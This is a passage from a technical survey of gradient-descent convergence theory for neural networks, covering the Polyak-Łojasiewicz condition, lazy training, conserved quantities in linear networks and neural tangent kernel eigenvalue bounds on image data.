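Suppose the two-weight network starts at a = 3, b = 0, where b is the first-layer weight and a the output weight. Its output is zero and its loss is ½, as at the origin, but the criterion now holds because 1 < 9/4. The flow ends near (3.02, 0.33). The large output weight gives the first layer a large gradient, so the weights move only a short distance to reach zero loss.

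Chatterjee proved that the same kind of starting point works for networks of any fixed depth and width. The activations must be smooth and strictly increasing, with σ(0) = 0, like tanh. All biases and first-layer weights start at zero, the weights between hidden layers start positive, and the output weights start above an explicit threshold. If the training inputs are linearly independent, gradient flow and gradient descent with small steps converge exponentially to zero training error.

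The proof uses only the first layer's part of K. The derivative of the output with respect to the weight from input coordinate s to neuron j is x_s·q_j(x), where q_j(x) is the sum, over all paths from neuron j to the output, of the product of the weights and activation slopes along each path. With positive weights and slopes, the terms of this sum cannot cancel. The smallest eigenvalue of K is then at least the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products x_i · x_j, times a positive factor that grows with the square of the output weights. The initial loss does not grow with these weights, because the untrained network outputs zero. Large enough output weights therefore satisfy the criterion.

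Linear independence is a severe restriction, since n inputs of dimension d can be independent only if n ≤ d. For CIFAR10, this allows at most 3,072 of the 50,000 images. When the inputs are independent, a linear model can fit any labels, and its loss is convex with a constant, nonsingular K. The theorem shows that gradient descent on a nonlinear network, from a particular starting point, does not get stuck on a problem that a linear model could solve. Chatterjee states that the paper offers no guarantee for ordinary deep learning, where n is much larger than d, and none about errors on new data.

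For a standard Gaussian start, the theorem guarantees convergence only if the weights after the first layer all lie between 2M and 3M for some M of at least 1. In a network with two hidden layers of five neurons each, this condition applies to 30 weights with standard deviation 0.45, and the probability of meeting it is below 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Gaussian starts succeed far more often than that, but this theorem does not explain why.

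Chatterjee tested the positive start on small synthetic problems with networks of that size. The loss fell nearly linearly on a logarithmic scale over 4,000 steps, while the loss from Gaussian starts did not consistently reach zero. With ten neurons per layer, the Gaussian starts improved but could still be much slower. The output weights in the main comparison were 1, below the theorem's threshold for those hidden weights, which is above 1.25, so the experiment supports the design of the start but not the theorem.

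### Lazy training comes from scale

In Chatterjee's networks the weights barely need to move, as in very wide ones. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) had named this behaviour lazy training and traced it to the scale of the output instead of the number of neurons. Chatterjee's criterion gives a quick proof of that paper's main result for the squared loss.

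Take a network of any width whose K is positive definite at the start, with smallest eigenvalue λ, and whose outputs on the training inputs are all zero. By continuity, there is a ball of some radius R on which the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ/2. Now multiply the network's output by a constant s. This multiplies J by s and K by s², but the initial residual is still −y, because s times zero is zero. The criterion becomes

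‖y‖ < R·s·√(λ/2).

R and λ are properties of the unscaled network, so the condition always holds for large enough s. The training error then falls to zero exponentially, and the weights move at most √(2/λ)·‖y‖/s. This bound shrinks as s grows, with the width held fixed.

The network's output must be zero at the start, since otherwise the initial residual would grow with s. Chizat and colleagues achieve this by pairing neurons whose outputs cancel, as Zhu did, or by subtracting the untrained network's output from the trained network's.

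The same reasoning shows that s > 4ℓ‖y‖/σ² is enough, where σ is the smallest singular value of J at the start and J changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance. Chizat and colleagues' theorem requires s > 32ℓ‖J‖‖y‖/σ³, a threshold 8‖J‖/σ times as large, but it covers every smooth and strongly convex loss. The two-weight network started at (3, 0) meets the first condition without scaling, while the second would require s above 3.6.

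Scaling by s multiplies every eigenvalue of K by s², so the largest stable step size shrinks by the same factor. A large s therefore does not make the loss fall faster per step than it does for the unscaled linearised network.

Chizat and colleagues also give a rough test that involves only the starting point. Training is lazy if

‖r(0)‖ · ‖D²f‖/‖Df‖²

is much less than 1, where Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One step of gradient descent then changes the loss by a much larger fraction than it changes J. Multiplying the output by s multiplies D²f by s and ‖Df‖² by s², so the quantity falls as 1/s.

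For a two-layer network with m neurons and a prefactor c in front of the sum, the test quantity is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(mc). With the usual prefactor c = 1/√m, it vanishes as the network widens, so the wide networks of Jacot and colleagues and of Du and colleagues become lazy. With c = 1/m, the bound stays of order 1 at any width, and the neurons keep moving substantially even at infinite width, a regime called the mean-field limit. Large starting weights act like a large s, because multiplying all the weights of a q-layer ReLU network without biases by a constant λ multiplies its output by λ^q. This is why Nguyen and Mondelli, and Bombari and colleagues, used very large starting weights to prove convergence at modest widths.

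Lazy networks perform badly, however. Chizat and colleagues trained widened image classifiers on CIFAR10, once normally and once with the output multiplied by 10⁷, which made them behave like their linearisations:

| Network | Scale | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, widened | 1 | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, widened | 10⁷ | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, widened | 1 | 99.4% | 91.0% |
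| ResNet-18, widened | 10⁷ | 55.0% | 56.7% |

A linear classifier on fixed random features had already reached 84.2 per cent on the test images. The low training accuracy is more striking, since a linear model with far more parameters than examples should be able to fit the data. Chizat and colleagues attribute it to a badly conditioned linearised model, whose slow directions had not converged when training stopped. A guarantee of exponential convergence at a very small rate is compatible with failing to fit four in ten training images.

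### Measuring the constant during training

Aich, Aich and Wade (2025), in *From Sublinear to Linear*, study when networks of ordinary width satisfy the PL condition. They divide the loss and K by n. If the smallest eigenvalue of K/n is λ at the start, K/n changes by at most ℓ_K per unit of distance, and the region around the start has radius R, then the PL condition holds there with constant λ − ℓ_K·R, provided this is positive. This is the argument of Liu and colleagues without the requirement of large width. Unlike Chatterjee, Aich and colleagues assume rather than prove that gradient descent stays in the region. They proved this earlier for step sizes that shrink over time, but not for the fixed step size that gives the exponential rate.

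They then measured these quantities in a network with four hidden layers of width 512, trained on 11,982 handwritten 3s and 8s with a step size of 0.001. The smallest eigenvalue fell from 0.0793 to 0.0619, mostly in the first 15 of 250 steps, and the weights moved a distance of 0.174. Between steps 20 and 200, the ratio of half the squared gradient to the excess loss never fell below 6.87, and the excess loss shrank by about 1.5 per cent per step.

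The observed ratio is over a hundred times the eigenvalue meant to explain it. An excess loss that shrinks by 1.5 per cent per step halves every 46 steps, whereas a PL constant of 0.062 would guarantee a halving only about every 11,000 steps. The true gap is wider, because the eigenvalue comes from a sample of 100 images. Adding examples to K can only lower its smallest eigenvalue, and K/n then divides by a larger n, so the value for the full training set is at most 0.0005. The gradient was large because the residual lay mostly in directions where K has large eigenvalues.

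Aich and colleagues also measured the excess loss relative to the final loss of the same run, about 0.049. Their ratio is therefore evidence of exponential decay towards that level, but it does not show whether the network would have reached zero loss.

At width 1,024, the same step size moved the weights a distance of 1.87, out of the region where K was stable. Halving the step size cut the distance to 0.158 and gave the largest PL ratio of the study. Whether the weights stay in the stable region around a good starting point therefore also depends on the step size, which a criterion for gradient flow does not take into account.

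Wang uses a different local condition from the PL condition. It compares the direction of the gradient with the direction towards a nearby point of zero gradient, and allows the two to differ by an amount proportional to the squared gradient. Any continuously differentiable function satisfies this for some constant at points where the gradient is at least a chosen tolerance. The condition is mild enough that it can hold for transformers, but unlike the PL condition, it does not give an exponential rate.

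### Ten years of criticism

Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt's 2016 paper on the PL condition won a test-of-time award in 2026, and they marked the award by collecting the objections to it in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026). They report that one conference rejected the paper, partly over a mathematical error, and that a reviewer there doubted whether it was useful in practice. Some of the objections concern the paper itself, such as missing credit to Jérôme Bolte and others. The PL condition also turned out to be equivalent to the older "error bound" of Luo and Tseng, under which the gradient's norm is at least proportional to the distance from the nearest minimum.

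The condition is also hard to verify for neural networks. The training loss is a sum over examples, and a sum of functions that satisfy the condition need not satisfy it, so checking each example separately is not enough. The constant μ can be so small that the guarantee is useless, as Francis Bach pointed out in 2015. If μ/β is one in a million, the condition guarantees only a one per cent reduction in the loss after 10,000 steps, while the standard bound for convex functions, which shrinks as 1/k after k steps, falls by a factor of 10,000. Karimi and colleagues also concede that the condition cannot hold globally for standard networks, that it is too weak to give the speed-up that momentum brings to strongly convex problems, and that their analysis of stochastic gradients rested on contradictory assumptions.

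The remaining complaint is that functions satisfying the PL condition are "basically" strongly convex. Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2026), in *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares*, show how much truth there is in it. If a function on ordinary Euclidean space has derivatives of all orders and satisfies the PL condition everywhere, it must have the form

L(w) = L* + ‖φ(w)‖²,

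where φ(w) is a list of smooth functions whose Jacobian has full rank at every w. This is a squared loss with φ in the role of the residual and a tangent kernel matrix that is never singular. A positive λ_min(K) was one way to obtain the PL condition, and the theorem shows that, for smooth functions on the whole space, there is essentially no other.

The set of minima must also be a smooth surface that can shrink continuously to a point within itself. If it is bounded, it must be a single point. When the surface has the shape of a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space, a smooth change of coordinates turns the loss into a sum of squares, which is convex. In dimension three and higher, some of these surfaces have other shapes, and no such change of coordinates exists for them.

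This gives a second reason why the two-weight network cannot satisfy the condition everywhere. Its solutions ab = 1 form two separate branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative, and a set in two pieces cannot shrink to a point within itself. Any smooth network whose solutions form separate pieces also cannot satisfy the condition everywhere, even if its gradient is zero only at solutions. Boumal and colleagues give an example of a function whose gradient is zero only at two isolated minima.

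Sontag (2026), in *Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares*, extends the theorem to a weaker "semiglobal" condition, in which the lower bound on the gradient can level off or shrink when the loss is large. Logistic regression satisfies this condition but not the original. The two-weight network satisfies neither, because the weaker condition still requires a nonzero gradient wherever the loss is above its minimum.

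## Linear networks, where a conserved quantity replaces width

The two-weight network does not satisfy the PL condition everywhere, but gradient flow still drives its training error to zero from almost every starting point. It does so because one quantity stays constant during training and keeps K away from zero, however far the weights move. The argument extends to linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn with no activation in between:

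f(x) = W_N ⋯ W_2 W_1 x.

Such a network can represent only linear functions of x. Its loss is convex in the product of the matrices but not in the matrices themselves. K can grow or shrink by orders of magnitude during training. If no linear function fits the labels, the loss can't reach zero, and the results below then apply to the difference between the loss and that of the best linear fit.

### Two weights and one constant

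Write the two-weight network as f = uv with target 1, so that r = uv − 1. Gradient flow gives du/dt = −rv and dv/dt = −ru. Both u² and v² then change at the rate −2ruv, so their difference c = u² − v² never changes. As before, K is the sum of the squared weights, u² + v². Since (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4u²v²,

K = √(c² + 4u²v²) ≥ |c|.

The residual equation gives dL/dt = −2KL, and therefore L(t) ≤ L(0) exp(−2|c|t). This is exponential convergence with a single neuron, whenever c is not zero. Here is how four starting points behave:

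| Start (u, v) | c | K at the start | Smallest K | K at the end | Time for the loss to fall a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.47 | 1.6 |
| (0.01, 0.01) | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 2 | 8 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | tends to 0 | 0 | never |
| (1.01, −1) | 0.02 | 2.02 | 0.02 | 2 | 8 |

From (2, 0), K never drops below 4, so the bound guarantees that the loss falls by a factor of a million by time 1.73. Chatterjee's criterion narrowly fails to cover this starting point, because it requires |uv − 1| to be strictly less than K/4 and both equal 1 there.

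From (0.01, 0.01), the loss falls by only about one per cent in the first two units of time. K then grows ten-thousandfold and the loss drops rapidly. If K had stayed at its initial value, the millionfold reduction in loss would have taken about 35,000 units of time. Although c is zero here, K stays positive because uv can never reach zero. The output uv starts closer to 1 than an output of zero would be, and the loss never rises. In *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021) call this condition "sufficient margin" and a nonzero c "sufficient imbalance". Either is enough for exponential convergence.

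The start (1, −1) has neither. Its K is ten thousand times larger than that of (0.01, 0.01), but the output must pass through zero to get from −1 to 1, and with c = 0, K falls to zero as the output does. The solution is u² = v² = 1/(2e^(2t) − 1), so both weights shrink to zero and the loss tends to ½. Only starts on the line v = −u fail. If u starts at 1.01 instead of 1, the flow gets past the origin and reaches zero loss.

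### Two layers of any size

With m neurons, each neuron j has a vector u_j of input weights and a vector v_j of output weights. Gradient flow now conserves u_j · u_k − v_j · v_k for every pair of neurons, as well as the difference of squared lengths for each neuron. Suppose a network with one input and one output averages the neurons (1, −1) and (1, 1). Each neuron has c = 0, and the first would get stuck on its own. But the conserved quantity for the pair is 1·1 − (−1)·1 = 2, which is enough to keep the network from getting stuck.

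Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, express the condition through the covariance of the weights. Join u_j and v_j into one vector w_j, and let Σ be the average of w_j w_j^T over the neurons. Let S be the diagonal matrix with +1 for each input coordinate and −1 for each output coordinate. Define a_+ as the largest number a for which Σ − aS has no negative eigenvalue, and a_− in the same way for Σ + aS. Their sum g is the support gap. If g is positive at the start, the excess loss at time t is at most exp(−2μgt) times its initial value, where μ is the PL constant of the loss as a function of the product matrix. For the squared loss, μ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the inputs' second-moment matrix. (Time here runs m times faster than in ordinary gradient flow, to make different widths comparable.)

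Gradient flow applies the same linear map Φ to every w_j, and ΦSΦ^T = S. Hence Σ − a_+S equals Φ(Σ_0 − a_+S)Φ^T at every time, where Σ_0 is the initial covariance, so Σ − a_+S never acquires a negative eigenvalue. On the input coordinates, this means the average of u_j u_j^T has no eigenvalue below a_+. Likewise, the average of v_j v_j^T has none below a_−. Let E be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product matrix. The loss falls at a rate of at least g‖E‖², and by the PL condition ‖E‖² is at least 2μ times the excess loss.

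For a single neuron with one input and one output, g is |c|, and the theorem recovers the rate 2|c|. For the pair (1, −1) and (1, 1), Σ is the identity matrix and g is 2, so with μ = 1 the loss falls at least as fast as exp(−4t). The gap is positive for any Σ without a zero eigenvalue, and for some singular Σ. If the gap is zero, training can fail. For example, if a network has two inputs and two outputs, and every neuron has zero weight on the second input and the second output, then the gradient is zero for the task of copying the second input to the second output, and the weights never change.

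For the squared loss, the same rate follows from Min and colleagues' bound, which uses the eigenvalues of the matrix with entries u_j · u_k − v_j · v_k. Zhang and Peyré extend it to other losses and also treat random starting weights and finite steps.

Width matters much less here than in the kernel proofs. If all the weights start as independent Gaussians with variance σ², Σ is close to σ² times the identity, and the rate is close to 4μσ². A width proportional to the number of inputs plus outputs is enough to keep any chosen fraction of this rate, though the constant of proportionality is not stated. The required width does not depend on the number of training examples. Starting the input weights at zero and only the output weights at random reduces it to a multiple of the number of outputs. For 784 inputs and 10 outputs, this means a multiple of 10 instead of 794.

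With too few neurons, the gap g can still be zero. For one output, D inputs and at most D/16 neurons, a Gaussian start for all the weights gives g = 0 with probability close to 1 when D is large. The theorem then gives no guarantee, though training may still succeed. Width also affects the initial error, because the untrained network's random output adds σ⁴ d_in d_out/(2m) to the expected squared loss, where d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs.

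### Finite steps make the constant drift

Gradient descent does not conserve c exactly. In the two-weight network, as Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, notes, one step gives

c(k+1) = (1 − η²r(k)²) c(k).

Because the residual shrinks exponentially, the sum of r(k)² is finite, and c loses only a limited fraction of its value during training. Starting from (2, 0) with η = 0.1, it falls from 4 to 3.94. In larger networks the drift is also of order η² per step, but *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that it can be positive or negative, so a proof has to bound it.

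Zhang and Peyré track how far ΦSΦ^T has moved from S. Each step adds an error of at most η²‖E‖² and slightly amplifies the earlier errors. Each step also lowers the loss by at least a constant times η‖E‖², so the sum of η‖E‖² over all steps is at most a constant times the initial excess loss. The added errors have an extra factor of η, so the total drift is at most proportional to η. Their cap on η keeps the drift small enough to preserve at least 71 per cent of both a_+ and a_−, and each step then multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − μηg/√2.

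The cap on the step size is explicit, but it shrinks exponentially as √(initial excess loss)/g grows. For the two-neuron example, the cap is about 0.00054, whereas steps of up to about 0.71 are stable near the solution. At the capped step size, the theorem guarantees a millionfold reduction after about 18,000 steps.

### More layers

In a deep linear network, gradient flow conserves W_{j+1}^T W_{j+1} − W_j W_j^T for every pair of neighbouring layers. *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Arora, Golowich and colleagues, 2018) assumes that these differences start close to zero, meaning that the network is nearly balanced. In the two-weight network this means c ≈ 0, so the convergence proof has to rely on the margin.

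If the N layers are exactly balanced, they share the same nonzero singular values, which are the N-th roots of those of the product matrix W. The loss then falls at a rate of at least σ_min(W)^(2(N−1)/N) times the squared norm of the gradient with respect to W, so it is enough to keep W away from singular matrices. Arora and colleagues assume that the inputs are whitened, so that their second-moment matrix is the identity and the excess loss is half the squared distance from W to a target matrix Φ. They also assume that W starts within σ_min(Φ) − s of Φ for some margin s > 0. Any singular matrix is at least σ_min(Φ) from Φ, and the distance from W to Φ never grows, so σ_min(W) never falls below s. The hidden layers only need to be as wide as the smaller of the input and output dimensions.

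Each step then removes at least the fraction η s^(2(N−1)/N) of the excess loss. The guarantee requires very small initial differences and step sizes. With three layers, one output, a target of length 1 and s = ½, the initial differences may be at most 0.000036 and the step size at most 6 × 10⁻⁷. At the largest allowed step size, the guaranteed rate takes 58 million steps to reduce the excess loss by a factor of a million.

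Gradient descent can fail if either condition on the initialisation is missing. A small Gaussian initialisation is likely to be nearly balanced, and with one output its margin is positive about half the time, but a very small initialisation also makes s tiny. Arora and colleagues avoid this conflict by drawing W itself at random and splitting it evenly between the layers.

They tested this on a regression task with 2,565 examples of 128 features, using networks with hidden layers of width 32. When the layers were initialized separately, a network with three weight matrices converged within a few hundred steps, but only for a limited range of initial weight sizes. With eight weight matrices the range was narrower, and outside it training often failed to converge within a million steps. With balanced initialization, both networks converged quickly at nearly every initial weight size tried.

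A network with one neuron per layer gives a simple explanation for the failures at depth eight. Its output is a product of N weights, and the gradient for each weight contains the product of all the others. If the weights start as standard Gaussians, their average absolute value is 0.8, so with N = 50 the product of the other 49 has an average absolute value of about 0.000016. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved that from this initialisation, with probability close to 1, the number of steps needed to get within a fixed distance of the minimum loss grows exponentially with N. This holds even if the step size also grows exponentially with N, up to some limit.

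If the target is negative, training is still slow when every weight starts near 1, even though the initial product is not tiny. The differences between the squared weights are nearly conserved, so the weights shrink together and their product becomes exponentially small before one of them crosses zero. This is the deep version of the start (1.01, −1). Shamir also proved a nearly matching upper bound for the squared loss with a negative target: gradient descent reaches error ε in at most exp(Õ(N)) · log(1/ε) steps, where Õ hides logarithmic factors. The loss therefore still converges exponentially, but too slowly to be useful for deep chains.

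A matrix can change from one value to another without passing through zero, so wider layers may avoid the problem. Shamir trained products of up to eight 25 × 25 matrices towards minus the identity. Training time grew exponentially with depth when the matrices started from a standard Gaussian or very close to the identity, but not when they started from a larger perturbation of the identity.

Du and Hu (2019), in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, showed that enough width removes the exponential dependence for a Gaussian start, with no assumption on the data. Up to logarithms and the size of the target, each hidden layer needs a width of order

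N · rank · κ³ · d_out,

where the rank is that of the table of inputs and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of its matrix of inner products. Training takes of order κ log(1/ε) steps, the same as for ordinary linear regression. With ten layers, rank 100 and ten outputs, the width is 10⁴ times an unstated constant for κ = 1, and 10⁷ times that constant for κ = 10. The proof does not rely on the conserved quantities. Products of wide random matrices change lengths only moderately, and Du and Hu show that K therefore stays well conditioned throughout training, so in deep networks with an ordinary start, width is back in its old role.

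A weaker result holds without a condition on width. Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege (2021), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent with suitable step sizes reaches a global minimum from almost every initialization if the network has two layers. For three or more layers, they proved only that the product of the weight matrices converges to the best matrix of some rank, which may be lower than the maximum the network allows. Neither result includes a convergence rate.

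### Adding an activation

Part of the conservation law holds for ReLU networks. Doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so the loss has no slope along that direction. Under gradient flow, the squared lengths of the two weight vectors therefore change at the same rate, and their difference stays constant. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved this for every neuron in networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU activations. The argument does not apply to tanh, because tanh(2z) is not 2 tanh(z).

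This law explains why Dana and colleagues required large output weights at the start. If an output weight starts at least as large in magnitude as the length of its neuron's input weight vector, it stays that way, so it cannot change sign while the input weight vector is nonzero. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) uses the same quantity to analyse a ReLU network with two neurons, and bounds how far the quantity drifts under gradient descent.

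Du, Hu and Lee also showed that the quantities linking different neurons are conserved only if there is no activation between the two layers. The argument for the pair (1, −1) and (1, 1) depends on these quantities, so Zhang and Peyré's theorem does not carry over to ReLU networks.

In a ReLU network, a large difference in squared lengths also does not keep K positive. Consider f = v σ(u) with target 1, where σ is the ReLU, starting from u = −2 and v = 0. The conserved quantity is 4, as it was for the start (2, 0), and a linear network would converge equally fast from both starts. But the ReLU neuron is inactive, so K is zero and the weights never move. A proof for ReLU networks must therefore also show that enough neurons stay active on every training example, which the conservation law does not guarantee.

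## Image classifiers, where the smallest eigenvalue is nearly zero

If every training example has an active neuron, the diagonal entries of K are positive, but K can still be nearly singular. This happens with photographs because some of them closely resemble one another, which makes the smallest eigenvalue of K close to zero at any width, even before training begins. The convergence theorems still hold, but the rate they guarantee is far slower than the rate at which image classifiers actually train.

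### One close pair is enough

For a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights and two unit inputs at an angle θ, the limit kernel has ½ on the diagonal and cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π) off it. The smallest eigenvalue is the difference between these two numbers. When θ is small, cos θ is close to 1, so

λ_min ≈ ½ − (π − θ)/(2π) = θ/(2π).

A random neuron is active on one of the two inputs but not the other with probability θ/π, and only these neurons can push the two outputs apart.

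Adding examples to K cannot raise its smallest eigenvalue, so the closest pair in a data set sets an upper bound on λ_0. Two photographs that differ by one per cent of their length are about 0.01 radians apart, which gives λ_0 ≤ 0.0016. If a training set of 50,000 images includes one such pair, and the unstated constants are set to 1, the theorem of Du and colleagues requires about 2 × 10³⁹ neurons and a step size of at most 6 × 10⁻¹³. At that step size, it guarantees that the loss halves in about 10¹⁵ steps.

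Much of this comes from looseness in the proof, but some of it is real. Suppose K stays fixed and its largest eigenvalue is a tenth of n, or 5,000. Gradient descent is then stable only for step sizes below 0.0004, and the difference between the two similar photographs' residuals shrinks by less than one part in a million per step.

### Bounds from the number, dimension and separation of the inputs

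Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar (2020), in *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied deep ReLU networks on random inputs of length about √d, where d is the input dimension. They proved that λ_0 is at least of order d with high probability, as long as n grows no faster than some power of d. Without biases, K scales with the squared length of the inputs, so for inputs of unit length λ_0 stays above a constant. At finite width, one layer of about n neurons, up to logarithms, is enough to keep λ_min(K) at this level at the start of training. This layer can be anywhere in the network, and the other layers can be much narrower.

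The proof replaces each input with the list of all products of r of its coordinates. For unit inputs, the inner product of two such lists is (x_i · x_j)^r, so a cosine of ½ becomes about 0.001 when r = 10. The lists are then almost perpendicular, and the matrix of their inner products is far from singular. But the bound also includes the square of the ReLU's r-th Hermite coefficient, which measures how much of the function the degree-r Hermite polynomial accounts for. This factor falls from 0.08 at r = 2 to 0.0005 at r = 10. For two inputs 0.01 radians apart, r would have to be about 14,000 just to bring the cosine down to ½, and the factor would then be below 10⁻¹¹.

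Random inputs in high dimension almost never come that close, but photographs do. Nguyen and colleagues note that their main assumption, which limits how much any smooth function of the data can fluctuate, covers images from a generative network. But they also require the data to spread out by about √d. A generator given far fewer than d random numbers can achieve this only by magnifying small differences in its input, which weakens the limit on fluctuations.

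*Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, by Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar, assumes only that the inputs, which need not be random, are unit vectors at least δ from one another and from one another's negatives. For a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained, λ_min(K) is then at least of order δ²/d³, up to logarithms, and at most of order the distance between the two closest inputs. The upper bound follows from considering that pair, because λ_min(K) is at most half the squared distance between the output gradients of any two examples.

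For n points drawn uniformly from the sphere, the two bounds become n^(−4/(d−1)) and n^(−2/(d−1)). With 50,000 points, and ignoring constants and logarithms, λ_min lies

- between 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ in three dimensions,
- between 0.008 and 0.09 in ten dimensions, and
- close to 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR10 image.

Photographs are more like the low-dimensional cases than the last one, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar and the images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

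Newer work has narrowed the gap between δ² and δ. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, proved that for ReLU networks with biases and at least two hidden layers, λ_0 is proportional to the smallest distance between two inputs, up to a constant factor that depends only on d and the depth. They do not give the constant's value, so the result shows how λ_0 shrinks as a data set grows but not how large it is for CIFAR10. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) bounds λ_0 from below in terms of the separation between inputs for two-layer ReLU networks with biases. It appends a 1 to every input and rescales it to unit length, so x and −x no longer point in opposite directions.

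Depth helps a little, because each extra layer separates close inputs further. For two inputs a small angle θ apart and a network with H hidden layers, all of them trained, the ratio of λ_min to the diagonal entries of the limit kernel is about Hθ/(2π). *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) explains that the rescaled limit kernel approaches an invertible matrix as the depth grows, but the trained network can no longer tell new inputs apart. It shows that letting the depth and the stopping time grow suitably with the data set avoids this problem.

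### Where the error lies

A small λ_0 slows training only to the extent that the residual has a component along the corresponding eigenvector. Arora and colleagues had already built this into their 2019 bound, in which the component v_i · y of the labels along each eigenvector v_i of the limit kernel shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue λ_i. They tested the worst case by using the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue as the labels for two-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR, and gradient descent was very slow, as predicted. The bound requires an even wider network than the original proof. Predicting the length of the residual to within ε, with starting weights as small as the theorem requires, takes a width of order n⁸/(λ_0⁴ δ⁶ ε⁴), where δ is the probability of failure.

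This prediction requires all n label components. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, by Marreddy and Liu, replaces these components with a scaling law. They trained a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR10 images for 200 steps of full-batch gradient descent with a step size of 0.01. The loss fell quickly, while the standard bound, exp(−ηλ_min k) times the initial loss, stayed almost flat. After 200 steps ηk is only 2, so a ten per cent fall in the bound would have required λ_min above 0.05.

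They then found that, except for the top few eigenvectors, the squared label component (v_i · y)² was roughly proportional to λ_i², and the squared residual component (v_i · r)² was roughly proportional to λ_i. The pattern held throughout training, in both the convolutional network and a fully connected network of width 512. They used batches of 100 images, because the smallest eigenvalues of larger matrices are too small to compute reliably, and averaged the results over 500 batches.

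Two inputs are enough to see where the λ² comes from. Rescale K so that its diagonal entries are 1, and let φ be the angle between the two output gradients:

K = [[1, cos φ], [cos φ, 1]].

The eigenvalues are 1 + cos φ, with eigenvector (1, 1)/√2, and 1 − cos φ, with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2. For close inputs, 1 − cos φ is about Hθ/(2π), as above. Now assume that similar inputs have similar labels, so that |y_1 − y_2| is at most a constant C times ‖x_1 − x_2‖. The squared label component along the slow eigenvector is then

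(y_1 − y_2)²/2 ≤ C²‖x_1 − x_2‖²/2 = C²(1 − cos θ) ≈ C²θ²/2,

which is of order λ_min². The same pair of inputs that makes λ_min small also makes the labels almost equal, so the slow direction has almost nothing to learn. Marreddy and Liu extend the argument to larger data sets that contain one close pair.

Random labels break the assumption. If two images 0.01 radians apart have labels +1 and −1, C must be at least 200, and the label component along the slow direction is as large as it can be. The derivation is also weaker than the measurements in one respect, since it bounds the component from above and does not show that it is proportional to λ². (If the two labels are equal, the component is zero.)

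### A bound that uses the whole spectrum

If the squared residual components at the start are cλ_i for some constant c, and K stays constant, the loss after k steps is

L(k) = (c/2) Σ (1 − ηλ_i)^(2k) λ_i = (c/2) tr[(I − ηK)^(2k) K],

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The initial loss fixes c, so the curve has no free parameters once one knows K. In Marreddy and Liu's experiments it followed the real training loss closely on CIFAR10, and they report a much better match than the standard bound on four other image data sets.

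The theorem behind the formula assumes that the residual components are proportional to λ_i, which the two-input argument does not explain. An untrained network also gives similar outputs to similar inputs, so the argument would give λ² for the residual as well. The assumption must also hold with small relative error for every eigenvector, but the measurements exclude the top few, which contribute most to the trace. The theorem covers smooth, fully connected networks, but the experiments used ReLU networks, some of them convolutional.

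The required width also depends on the smallest eigenvalue. It equals the width from Liu and colleagues' PL argument divided by ε². For five hidden layers, it grows as the 34th power of 1/λ_min, so a λ_min of 0.01 contributes a factor of 10⁶⁸. Because ε is an error in the predicted loss and has to be fixed in advance, the formula describes training down to a chosen loss level, and a lower level needs a wider network.

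### An exponential that looks like a power law

The residual is a sum of n pieces, each of which decays exponentially, but the sum need not look exponential for any time that matters. Suppose that there are 50,000 examples and that the eigenvalues of K are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on down to 1/n², which is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. A power-law spectrum of this kind is what earlier studies found in several settings, including uniform data on the sphere. Under gradient flow with constant K, the remaining share of the initial loss is as follows:

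| Time | Squared residual components proportional to λ_i | Equal residual components | Guarantee from λ_min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 3.8% | 99.95% | over 99.99% |
| 10⁴ | 0.38% | 99.5% | over 99.99% |
| 10⁶ | 0.037% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10⁸ | 0.0026% | 58% | 92% |
| 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ % | 0.002% | 0.03% |

Step sizes here must stay below 2, so a time of 10⁸ means at least 50 million steps.

In the second column, the loss falls as the power law t^(−1/2), or tenfold for every hundredfold increase in time, until about time 10⁶. If the loss were plotted on a logarithmic scale against time, training would seem to be stalling. By time t, gradient flow has removed nearly all the error in directions where λ_i is well above 1/t. The remaining loss is the sum of the smaller eigenvalues, which shrinks as t^(−(q−1)/q) for eigenvalues i^(−q) with q > 1. The exponential rate applies only once the slowest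 direction is the only one left, at a time of order 1/λ_min, which is 2.5 billion here.

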